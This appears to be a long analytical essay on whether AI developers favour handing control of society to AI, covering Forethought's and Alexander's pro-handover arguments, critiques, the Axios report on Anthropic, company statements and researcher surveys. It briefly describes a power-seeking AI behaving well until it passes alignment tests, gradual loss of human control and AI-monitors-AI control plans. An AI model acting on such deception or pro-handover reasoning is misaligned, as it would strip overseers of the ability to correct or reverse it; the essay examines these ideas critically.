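Forethought, a research group, published a different argument, for handing control to AIs that reflect carefully on philosophy. Its author thinks such AIs are more likely than humans to find the right answers to important moral questions, and less likely to commit a moral catastrophe without noticing. The author responds to the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that the present course could disenfranchise far more beings, because many digital minds may exist and have no rights. One of the author's suggestions is to give AIs basic political rights.

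This argument is further from ordinary human interests than Alexander's, in which AI rules because that is good for people. Forethought's author thinks a government should also serve AIs. If digital minds greatly outnumbered people, a government that weighed everyone equally might often decide against humans. Some critics will see little difference between that and succession, although the author aims to avoid wronging anyone.

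### Proof, consent and a way back

Alexander requires people to be satisfied that the AI is aligned, but they could be wrong. Teslo doubts that they could ever determine whether it is. An AI that wanted power and understood the test would behave well until it had passed. It would also be hard to test how an AI behaves once nobody can overrule it, because people can still overrule it during any test.

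It is also unclear who "we" are. One laboratory's staff might be fully satisfied with their AI even though most of humanity had never been asked. Teslo can't see how the plan would get most people's consent, or what democracy would mean once it had been carried out. A worldwide referendum would answer part of this objection, but it would still bind the people who voted against a handover and everyone born later.

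Voters can normally remove a government that turns out badly. If people couldn't dismiss an AI they had handed control to, they would have to judge correctly the first time whether it was good. A defender of handover could say that a benevolent AI would give power back if asked, but if people can always dismiss the AI, they have only delegated power to it, which most critics would find much less alarming.

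Taking power back might be difficult even if the AI's instructions allowed it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people's participation. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens content, and citizens whose work nobody needs can't put pressure on a government by striking. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

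Some critics would object even to a handover that worked. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, lists Alexander's "God" version alongside much smaller events, such as sitting through a talk whose slides Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had obviously written. In another, a friend who had never speedrun Pokémon Blue set a world record after a couple of days of prompting Claude. Zhou had the same feeling each time. The complaint seems to be that people lose something when they no longer do difficult things themselves, even if the machine does them better. Alexander could reply that a good AI would understand this and leave people plenty to do. But running a country probably would not feel like an achievement if a better ruler had left the job to humans for their own good.

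Parekh objects to the idea of a single ruler. He expects billions of AIs to work for eight billion people, so there would be no single machine to put in charge. Many competing AIs could still leave people with little influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, without anyone having decided to let that happen.

### Teslo's estimate and Ball's "silent consensus"

Alexander does not build AI, so his essay can't show what people in the laboratories think. Teslo's essay of 11 November is more direct evidence. She writes that the laboratory employee who told her rule by a benevolent AI was not his "preferred outcome" spoke casually, as though someone else had already settled the question. She believes handoverists are sincere and rejects the idea that their talk is marketing. Successionism seems uncommon to her, and most people she meets want humanity to survive.

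Other writers have focused more on her estimate of support for handover than on her stories. Parekh reports the estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the laboratories hold "some version" of the view, with a higher share among people in core roles inside them. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community "supports" handover.

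Parekh says Teslo's range of views covers both people who welcome a benevolent superintelligence and people who are resigned to one because they fear something worse. Her laboratory employee would count as holding "some version" of the view, but he said he would prefer something else. If many of the others are like him, the share who want a handover could be much smaller than 30 per cent.

Neither Parekh nor Williams also mentions a sample, a list of questions or a number of people interviewed for the estimate, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. A newcomer meets people through her friends, and those who enjoy talking about the fate of humanity will be over-represented among the people she meets. The figure is best read as an intelligent observer's impression that the view is common, and it is not evidence that the share is nearer 35 per cent than 15.

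In a lecture at Harvard in October, Dean Ball of OpenAI also described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said it is a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that he despises it.

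Ball's main argument against inevitability is that believers have been wrong about the pace. He said that if someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is a reasonable point about timing but a weaker one about the outcome, since a slow change can still be complete. Ball accepts that he could be wrong, and said that if companies run by AI begin to beat those run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

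The lecture later appeared on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were Ball's own. It was published on 18 November, the same week that Anthropic went public. Ball works for OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and an attack on handing control to AI is convenient for OpenAI because Anthropic has a reputation for favouring it. But he accused the whole industry, including his employer, which makes him more believable, though he gave no figures.

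At least one prominent insider disputes Ball's description. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has disavowed the "silent consensus", according to *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One denial doesn't refute a claim about what most people in an industry expect, but it does show that the consensus is incomplete, even at the company critics most associate with it.

Teslo and Ball largely agree about the mood among AI developers. Teslo told the New York Times that people who create AI feel helpless, and that some want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. Her account is evidence that many of them expect control to pass to AI, and somewhat against the idea that most are working towards this because they want it.

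### The Axios report of 25 November

Two weeks after Teslo's essay appeared, Madison Mills of Axios reported that people at Anthropic held this view. Her article had two titles, one about "surrendering human free will" and the other about an "Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency".

The article makes a smaller claim. In the first sentence, Mills attributes to Anthropic "a common view" that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent systems. Later, Mills describes "a consensus" among "some employees", who expect people to hand authority to such systems safely and often think people should. A consensus among some employees could involve only a dozen people, while "common" suggests many more, and nothing in the article shows which is right.

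The power at stake also varies. Giving up free will would be a catastrophe, but people already hand some decisions to machines every day. Mowshowitz calls the framing "quite the uncharitable" one and points out that his own coding session with Claude involves handing decisions to an AI. Mills writes that the employees would hand over "authority", which lies somewhere between free will and everyday decisions. Whether those employees are handoverists depends on what kind of authority they meant and whether people could take it back.

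Mills attributes the claims about Anthropic to "sources" and "people familiar with internal discussions", but doesn't say how many or whether they worked at Anthropic. Castro says Axios counted more than two dozen sources at Anthropic and OpenAI for another story that week, about staff who feared that some unreleased models were unsafe. Anonymous sources are normal in reporting on secretive companies, and some of these people may have had good reason to fear for their jobs. But the critics Mills names (Sam Altman, Alexandr Wang and Ball) all work for competitors, and Mowshowitz thinks the article's phrase "top AI executives" is largely code for a line that often comes from OpenAI.

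Mills supports her account of Dario Amodei with four passages from his writing and interviews.

| Subject and occasion | What Amodei said | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, New York Times interview, February 2026 | In "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over" | A wish, for certain tasks |
| Defence, CBS interview, February 2026 | Fully autonomous weapons may be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first | A conditional judgement |
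| Research, interview, November 2024 | AI systems "will be the leaders" in laboratories and will order humans around | A prediction |
| The economy, *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | AI systems might hand out resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans" | One possibility among several |

Only the first is clearly something Amodei wants. Mills's summary is stronger than her quotations. She writes that he has "said repeatedly" that AI should take over life-critical decisions and that AI "should oversee research", but she quotes him only once on life-critical decisions, and on research he was describing what might happen.

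Critics still have some reason to worry about the first passage. An AI that brakes for a pedestrian makes a life-critical decision, but so does one that orders an evacuation or closes a border during an epidemic. If the only test is whether the machine saves more lives, the limits of the category are unclear. The remark about weapons may be more serious, because control of armed force is central to government. But Amodei was talking about responding to an enemy, and a country can use autonomous weapons while elected officials decide when to go to war.

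The passage about the economy looks less radical in context. Amodei raises the idea near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he admits that he doesn't know how people will earn a living once AI can do everything better. He also mentions a universal basic income, and says that all of these ideas have many possible problems. As Mills notes, he adds that the AIs' judgement could be "derived from human values". Even so, one of the possible answers he offers is an economy in which machines decide what people deserve, and that would give the machines enormous power.

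Readers disagree about the essay's general spirit. Zhou reads it as describing a future where "loving, paternalistic intelligences" do everything essential. Parekh classes Amodei as "ambiguous" because he once named the Culture, the civilisation in Iain M. Banks's novels, as the closest picture of a good future. In the Culture, benevolent AIs called Minds run society and humans live well under their care. Humans there have handed control to AI, but someone can admire the society's comfort and peace without wanting to be governed by AIs.

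Amodei also warns in *Machines of Loving Grace* against the kind of talk critics accuse him of. He is put off by AI leaders who speak of the future "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he thinks it is dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms. This fits badly with the 2023 Anthropic slide that Mills quotes, which promised a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The warning is decent evidence that Amodei doesn't worship AI, or at least that he dislikes others sounding as if they do. It is weak evidence of his views on handing control to AI, because a person could find religious language embarrassing and still want machines to govern.

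The best evidence against the headline is a remark Mills herself quotes. Amodei expects that people will often "want to stay in charge", and he accepts that their decisions may then be worse than an AI's. Handoverists of Alexander's kind would give up control to get better decisions, so the remark contradicts the central step of their argument.

### Amodei's denial and the case for doubting it

Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. According to Castro, he wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, and said people should refuse a ruler with concentrated power even if that ruler might decide things more efficiently.

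He also said that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task. He called the first "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He described his view as mixed on letting AI finish tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He would accept limits on AI that builds the next generation of AI too autonomously, and thought that some products might have to slow down or stop while people adapted to losing jobs.

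Amodei's distinction is useful, but some decisions are both tasks and acts of government. A tax office that lets an AI assess every return has automated a task, but it has also given away some of its power to govern if nobody can understand or overturn the assessments. Amodei's position depends on people remaining able to overrule the AI in cases like this, and he doesn't explain how to ensure that in the post as reported.

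Axios stood by its article. A spokesperson told Newsweek that the report "speaks for itself" and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The article gives the company's reply one sentence, though Axios ran a separate story about Amodei's post that afternoon, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). Amodei denied wanting to surrender free will, which is the headline's claim, and denied wanting AI to govern, but neither denial contradicts the report that some of his employees think otherwise.

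Williams does not believe him. Williams argues that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them is probably Tom Brown, a co-founder. Parekh says Brown expects a "handoff" and talked about it in a 2025 interview. Williams adds that the view is mainstream in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has a lot of influence at Anthropic. The view is also extremely unpopular with the public, so an executive who held it would have good reason to keep it private.

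Brown's expectation of a handoff is relevant to the claim about leadership, but it is evidence about Brown, and he could expect a handoff and still regret it. The argument from effective altruism is similarly weak, because a chief executive need not share the most common opinion in a movement that influences his company. Amodei's own writing is more direct evidence of his views, but it can be read either way.

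Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic's plans, came to the opposite conclusion about the denial. He found that it matched everything else Amodei had said in public, as far as he "or Opus" knew. Opus is an Anthropic model, so it isn't an ideal independent check. The closest thing he found to an exception was the 2023 slide, and he doubted it had gone through full corporate approval.

The denial alone should change few minds. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 40% chance that a particular executive secretly favours handover. If 90% of executives who favour it and 99% of those who don't would deny it when accused, a denial lowers that chance only to about 38%. The older remark about wanting to stay in charge is stronger evidence, because Amodei made it before he had an accusation to answer. On balance, he probably opposes letting AI govern but is willing to give it more important tasks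 than many people would like.

### What the companies say

Five days after the Axios report, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. It presents human control as the company's "core belief", and as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes the statement's two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on such limits.

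Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thinks this is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point, because a limit that evolves can rise whenever it would constrain development, and OpenAI also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A limit relative to people would even be compatible with Altman's old hope of merging with AI, since enhanced people could allow smarter machines. But Downes is a bit harsh, because OpenAI does say that progress should stop at a threshold if the safeguards aren't ready, and outsiders could one day see whether it stops.

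OpenAI had already written in an earlier statement, *Built for broad benefit*, that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control", so it did not invent this position to embarrass Anthropic. Altman warned the United Nations Security Council in September about systems making decisions that people no longer understand, and Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* reported similar remarks at the start of November. He seems to have since made the argument more often and more pointedly. Later in November, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", the same phrase Amodei used.

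Alexandr Wang expressed Meta's position in one sentence: "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wrote it after Anthropic had announced a famous result in mathematics, when Meta had reason to want to change the subject. The sentence doesn't commit Meta to any action, so it is very weak evidence of how the company would behave.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, had less to gain from what he said. According to Constantin, he agreed with Amodei's complaint that some chief executives repeat slogans about human control, when he could have joined in criticizing a competitor. His policy is "humanist superintelligence", which Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* describes as advanced AI built to work for people and humanity. That rules out succession but doesn't clearly rule out handover, because Alexander's godlike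 AI would also work for humanity.

Anthropic's most detailed position is in the constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. This is better evidence than a slogan because the company adopted it ten months before the dispute and intends it to affect how Claude behaves.

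But the constitution applies this priority to the present phase of AI development, because Anthropic thinks current models may be mistaken or have bad values without anyone realising. That reason would no longer apply if people became confident that a model's values were good, which is when Alexander would hand over control. The constitution therefore shows that Anthropic doesn't want today's Claude in charge, but not what Anthropic would want if it trusted Claude completely.

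All four companies have the same incentive to reject handing control to AI. Mills reports that some AI leaders are privately frustrated by talk of turning decisions over to AI, because they fear it will feed a public and political backlash. They would presumably object to it whether or not they shared the view. Anthropic's competitors also gain if customers and politicians see it as the strange one. Amodei called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" and said his rivals used the slogans without doing anything different in their products.

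His accusation is self-serving, but its broad outline is easy to check. Castro notes that the divide between the executives may be narrower than their rhetoric suggests, and Amodei's own point was that all the companies are building products that automate more and more complex work. If Meta and OpenAI reject handover and still build much the same thing as a company accused of wanting it, support for handover isn't needed to explain why any of them builds it.

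### Rejecting handover without a plan to avoid it

Mowshowitz accepts that most AI companies and their leaders don't want a handover, but thinks this settles very little. He argues that if people build superintelligent AIs, every arrangement he knows of for keeping humans in charge either involves something worse or would soon fail. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building such AIs. He therefore says that companies that reject a handover but keep building have "No Plan". They talk about democracy and hope that people and the new AIs will work something out together.

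Perhaps he dismisses the alternatives too quickly. People often control agents who know more than they do, as patients do with surgeons and ministers do with generals. But surgeons and generals depend on other people for their pay, are subject to the same laws, and don't think thousands of times faster than their supervisors. It isn't clear how many of the usual methods of control would still work without those conditions.

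The most developed alternative that Mowshowitz discusses comes from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants humans to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI. Trusted systems would stay ahead of untrustworthy ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Mowshowitz praises Barak's post, but notes that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set or impose one. OpenAI has proposed similar limits, which would work only if its competitors, including those in other countries, accepted them too.

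Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, has asked for companies to report to governments how much of the relevant work they have already automated. Such reports wouldn't prevent a handover of control to AI, but they would make it harder for one to happen unnoticed.

People could lose control to AI without ever deciding to give it up, and this possibility deserves more attention in arguments about who favours handing over control. Kulveit and colleagues describe how it could happen. Managers, officials and voters would each let AI do a little more because it did the job better, and those who refused would lose to those who didn't. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a related fear, that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore".

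An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon thinks something like this is already happening to organisations. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that betting on the machines has been the best predictor of success for decades. He thinks an organisation, whatever its original goal, ends up bringing that future about faster and "giving more of oneself to it". If he is right, a laboratory could help cause a handoff even if all its staff opposed it.

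## Surveys of AI researchers and informal counts

Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety hold some version of the handover view is an impression, and published surveys of AI researchers can neither confirm nor correct it. The two largest surveys cover thousands of people, but their main results measure forecasts and worries. Those results include nothing on whether AI should replace humanity, merge with people or govern, or on why respondents work on AI.

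### The two largest surveys

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed people who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to 18,459 working email addresses, offered most people $50 to take part and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Their three best-known questions were versions of one another, asking for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each version went to a random part of the sample.

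| Version of the question | Replies | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the second version was twice as high as to the first. The second probability can't be higher, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the answers clearly depend a lot on wording.

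The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. Someone who expects a benevolent AI to govern a thriving humanity might or might not count that as severe disempowerment, so the answers can't be used to estimate how many researchers expect a handover, let alone want one.

Another question asked how good or bad the long-run impact of AI would be for humanity if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents assigned probabilities adding up to 100% to several outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question gave respondents no way to say that they would welcome extinction. Richard Sutton, who asks people to take the point of view of the universe, could consistently call extinction extremely bad for humanity and still think the change worthwhile.

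Grace and colleagues also asked what speed of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose faster progress, 35% slower and 27% the current speed. Because the question was about what would be good for people, the 16% who chose "much faster" gave little evidence that they were impatient for a successor to humanity. Seventy per cent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which suggests that the field is not largely indifferent to human survival.

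The second survey came from University College London. In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers to take part, and they analysed 4,260 replies in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the replies they analysed came from about 4.3% of those invited.

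Their survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

This is decent evidence that AI researchers in general are not preoccupied with the end of humanity. It is much weaker evidence about how many would accept that end, because the question identifies only people who fear an outcome. A researcher who was happy for AI to replace humanity would name some other worry, perhaps that progress will stall, which was the main concern in 1% of answers. Most people who gave that answer were probably worried about their field or their funding, and the results don't distinguish them from successionists.

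### Questions that come close

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and 51% of respondents agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. This fits only part of what Dean Ball said about a "silent consensus" based on inevitability. The survey didn't define artificial general intelligence, and a person can be certain that such systems will exist without expecting them to run companies and governments. The link with speed is also hard to interpret. Some people may want to hurry because they think the technology is coming anyway, while others may believe it is inevitable because they want it.

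In a smaller survey that O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, 77% of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing artificial general intelligence directly. The other 23% preferred the direct pursuit. Of the questions in these surveys, this is the closest to one about aims. The 23% is still not a count of transhumanists, since someone might pursue general intelligence to cure diseases, to make money or because it is a fascinating problem.

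Other researchers have studied beliefs that could lead someone to favour AI successors. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences of its own. Someone who believes it could might value AI successors more, but might equally want to build fewer AIs to avoid mistreating them. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected expert forecasts about digital minds. Its named participants include philosophers such as David Chalmers, so it is a poor guide to what engineers at AI companies think.

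### Expecting extinction and approving of it

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought researchers' extinction estimates to a much larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Readers might naturally suspect that people who give such estimates and keep working on AI do not mind the outcome.

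Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher in Berkeley, is a clear counterexample. He put the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 at about 85%, far above the median in any version of Grace's question. He also wrote that he is most motivated to work on increasing the remaining 15% chance of survival, because "other futures do not have me or my human friends or family". He would count as an extreme pessimist in a survey of forecasts, and he strongly opposes replacing humanity.

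Conversely, a person could think extinction very unlikely, because governments will intervene or the technology will disappoint, and regret that AI won't replace us. Since people's forecasts need not match their preferences, the field's average forecast is almost no help in estimating how many people in it approve of AI replacing us.

### Paper authors and company leaders

Published researchers are also the wrong group for testing claims about the people in charge. In the University College London sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included government staff as well as company employees. Many people who build commercial AI, such as those who run computing clusters or design products, may never publish a paper.

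The main companies have too few leaders to noticeably change a survey's average. If ten of them had answered Grace's survey and all had favoured AI successors, they would have made up less than 0.4% of the 2,778 replies. The survey could therefore look reassuring even if every important chief executive held that view.

Company researchers differed slightly from academics in the London survey. They were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which is little evidence of cult-like belief. But O'Donovan and colleagues warn that researchers could become harder to hear from as AI research moves into companies with reasons to be secretive. Both surveys also predate the breakthroughs of 2026 that convinced many insiders that superintelligence was near, so opinion inside the laboratories may have changed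 since.

### Critch's informal estimate

Critch also made the best-known estimate of how common successionism is among AI developers. In 2024 he said that more than 1% of them, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay with causing human extinction to serve other goals. He based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom had told him that humanity probably didn't deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

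This is a personal estimate, since he gives a range rather than a count of people. If he spoke to 300 colleagues, for example, 1% would be three people and 10% would be thirty. His word "many" suggests a figure nearer the top of the range. The estimate is still far better than a single anecdote, because he was estimating a proportion and had a large number of conversations to draw on.

The main problem with Critch's estimate is whom he talked to. Before he made it, he had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and had co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality. People in these circles discuss extinction far more than most engineers do. They may be more likely to hold unusual views, or just more willing to voice them to someone who shares their interests. It isn't clear how to correct for this, and more conversations in the same circles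 wouldn't help.

His definition is also broad. He uses "successionism" to mean accepting that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes, and he lists several attitudes that could lead to it. Some involve approval, such as seeing AIs as humanity's children or thinking humanity worth sacrificing for a transhumanist future. Others are closer to ordinary selfishness, so someone who expects to die anyway and cares only about their own projects would count, even with no opinion about digital minds.

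Critch also had a reason to take the problem seriously. He runs an AI company, and he gave his estimate while explaining why he chose to work on healthcare, which he sees as one of the industries that could keep the economy serving people. That explanation depends partly on successionism being common enough to be dangerous. This doesn't make his estimate dishonest, and he would presumably have chosen different work if his conversations had reassured him.

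He expected a similar share of humanity, 1% to 10%, to come to tolerate an economy that no longer needs people. So even in his account, AI developers may not be very unusual. Their position distinguishes them, because a few dozen people with this attitude could do more harm in a leading laboratory than a few million could elsewhere.

His range and Teslo's impressions could both be right if 5% of the field accept extinction and a third favour some kind of benevolent AI rule. But both are informal estimates from overlapping social circles, so each only weakly confirms the other.

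### Researchers and the general public

Comparisons with surveys of the public suggest that AI researchers are unusually hopeful. O'Donovan and colleagues compared their results with a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of British adults.

| Opinion | AI researchers | British public |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
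| AI could not, or will not, have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

The comparison is rough because the researchers came from 92 countries and answered a year later, but those differences can't easily explain such large gaps. The gaps resemble Marvin Minsky's informal finding that his scientist friends wanted much longer lives than his audiences did.

The two groups agree much more about harms. Both chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime as their top three. Another survey, by Bao and colleagues, which O'Donovan and colleagues cite, found that 41% of 2,352 AI scientists saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public. Researchers typically seem to expect more good from AI than the public does, while still noticing the dangers.

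None of these comparisons concerns superintelligence or giving control to AI. A person can expect AI to improve schools and hospitals and still be appalled by the idea of an AI government, so researchers' greater optimism isn't evidence that they are more supportive of giving AI control. Asking researchers and the public the same question about control would be especially useful, because critics say that AI builders want a future the public would reject.

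### What non-response could hide

Even a survey with the right questions could mislead if few people answered it. Suppose researchers ask 2,000 laboratory employees whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity, and 300 (15%) reply, of whom 15 (5%) say yes. The true share of employees who would say yes could be anywhere from 0.75%, if all 1,700 who did not reply would have said no, to 85.75%, if they would all have said yes.

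The extreme cases are implausible, but moderate differences in willingness to reply can also skew the result. The next table shows the true share that would produce the same 5% result under different assumptions.

| How likely supporters are to reply, compared with others | True share of supporters |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 1.7% |
| Twice as likely | 2.6% |
| Equally likely | 5% |
| Half as likely | 9.5% |
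| One fifth as likely | 21% |

Surveys could plausibly overcount or undercount researchers with transhumanist views. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to Grace's survey. She told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that such surveys may attract junior people and those "keen to have their voices heard". That might well include people with grand theories about humanity's successors. But employees who fear losing their jobs if their answers leak would be less likely to respond.

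Researchers can reduce the problem. Grace and colleagues kept their invitations vague so that the subject would not attract people with strong opinions, and they found no sign of a response bias large enough to change their results much. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), compared the people who answered with those who didn't and found that 91% of the first group and 89% of the second were men. That is mildly reassuring about gender, but it doesn't show whether the people who didn't answer had different hopes for humanity, which researchers surveying successionism would need to know.

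### A survey that could settle how common these views are

A decisive survey would choose its respondents from staff lists instead of published papers. An independent body could ask each leading company for a list of employees by role and seniority, covering infrastructure engineers and product managers as well as researchers. It should invite all the senior staff, because there are too few of them to sample, and a random sample from each of the other groups. If a company refused to take part, the survey body should report the refusal rather than treat competitors' employees as a substitute.

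The questionnaire should begin with an open question about why people took their jobs, before any mention of gods or successors can influence the answer. It should then ask about each view separately.

| Subject | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Succession | If AI replaced humanity and no people survived, would that be good, acceptable or bad? |
| Merging | Would you want to join your own mind with a machine, and should other people have to? |
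| Handover | Should people give AI lasting control over government if tests showed it to be benevolent? |
| Taking control back | Would your answer change if people could never reverse the decision? |
| Worship | Do you think of any present or future AI as something people should worship? |

For the first three subjects, the survey should also ask respondents how likely they think the outcome is. Researchers could then separate people who expect an outcome and dread it from those who look forward to it. They should also ask software engineers outside AI and the general public the same questions. If 4% of AI laboratory staff and 4% of accountants would accept human extinction, that would be disturbing, but it would be little evidence about the AI industry in particular.

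Employees may not trust a survey company's promise of anonymity. One solution is to have each respondent roll a die in private, say yes on a six regardless of their opinion, and otherwise tell the truth. No individual yes would then prove that the person who gave it holds the view. Among 1,000 people, the die alone should produce about 167 yeses. If 208 people say yes, the extra 41 must have come from the remaining 833, which implies that about 5% hold the view. The estimate would be less precise, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, compared with less than one and a half for a direct question that everyone answered honestly.

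The response rate would also have to be far higher than in existing surveys. Even if 80% replied and 5% of them said yes, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 24%, depending on how the others would have answered. Researchers could narrow this range by pursuing a small random sample of the people who didn't reply much harder, with larger payments or a personal visit. If their answers resembled those of the original respondents, it would be reasonable to assume that the remaining nonrespondents were similar.

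This method would not work for the leaders themselves. Only a handful of people direct each company, so a result such as "two of the seven executives favour succession" would prompt attempts to identify the two. Combining the leaders of all the companies would protect them better, but would hide the differences between companies that matter most. The leaders would therefore have to answer under their own names, which would put pressure on them to give acceptable answers.

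## Histories and fieldwork on belief in the AI world

The heads of AI companies are too few to survey anonymously, so scholars and writers look for indirect evidence of their beliefs in what AI builders read, who funds them, which communities they come from and how they talk. This research can show where a founder got an idea. It is much less suited to counting believers, because researchers usually seek out the people with the most interesting views.

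### A chaplain among the technologists

In his book *Tech Agnostic*, Greg Epstein compares the technology industry with a religion, partly through interviews. Epstein, who wrote about Levandowski's AI church, is the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT. The book draws on his training to serve atheists and agnostics much as a minister serves a congregation.

He tried to reach Levandowski several times between 2018 and 2021 without a reply. He did reach Lincoln Cannon, the leading theologian of Mormon Transhumanism, who said of the Christian resurrection and the technological singularity, "In my mind they're the same thing." That clearly expresses a religious belief about technology, but Cannon runs a company in Utah that sells health supplements, so we learn little from his faith about the people who build AI. Cannon also contrasted his view with that of Ray Kurzweil, who he thought would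 say that God doesn't exist "yet".

Epstein thinks a thought experiment called Roko's Basilisk has had more influence than Levandowski's church. A user named Roko posted it on LessWrong, the forum Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In it, a benevolent future AI wants to have existed sooner, so it tortures everyone who heard about it and failed to help create it. Yudkowsky eventually banned the topic, saying the discussion had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". The idea does resemble hell, and some people evidently took it seriously, but it could frighten them without leading them to work at an AI laboratory. Dreading such a machine is also a reason to hope that nobody builds it.

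Epstein attributes the resemblance to religion to the fear of death and the wish to control one's fate, which affect atheists as much as anyone. He adds that wanting money, power or fame "is not ennobling", and that some people prefer a story grand enough to make ancient religions look small. If he is right, a founder who wanted to be rich and important could adopt such a story because it makes those wishes feel noble. His talk of transcendence would then be a result of his ambition rather than its cause.

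### Seven ideologies under one label

The best-known scholarly argument about the industry's motives comes from Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, who says Google fired her for raising concerns about language models. Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* is a transcript of a live event where they explained it. While writing a paper about the influence of eugenics on AI, they kept having to explain that the same people belonged to several movements. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected a singularity, had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. They used the acronym TESCREAL to avoid repeating such lists.

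| Ideology | Central idea, as Torres describes it |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance the human organism radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the early 1990s |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon tower over human intelligence |
| Cosmism | Colonise space and re-engineer the universe itself |
| Rationalism | Train people to think as rationally as possible |
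| Effective altruism | Do the most good possible |
| Longtermism | Judge present actions almost entirely by their effects on the far future |

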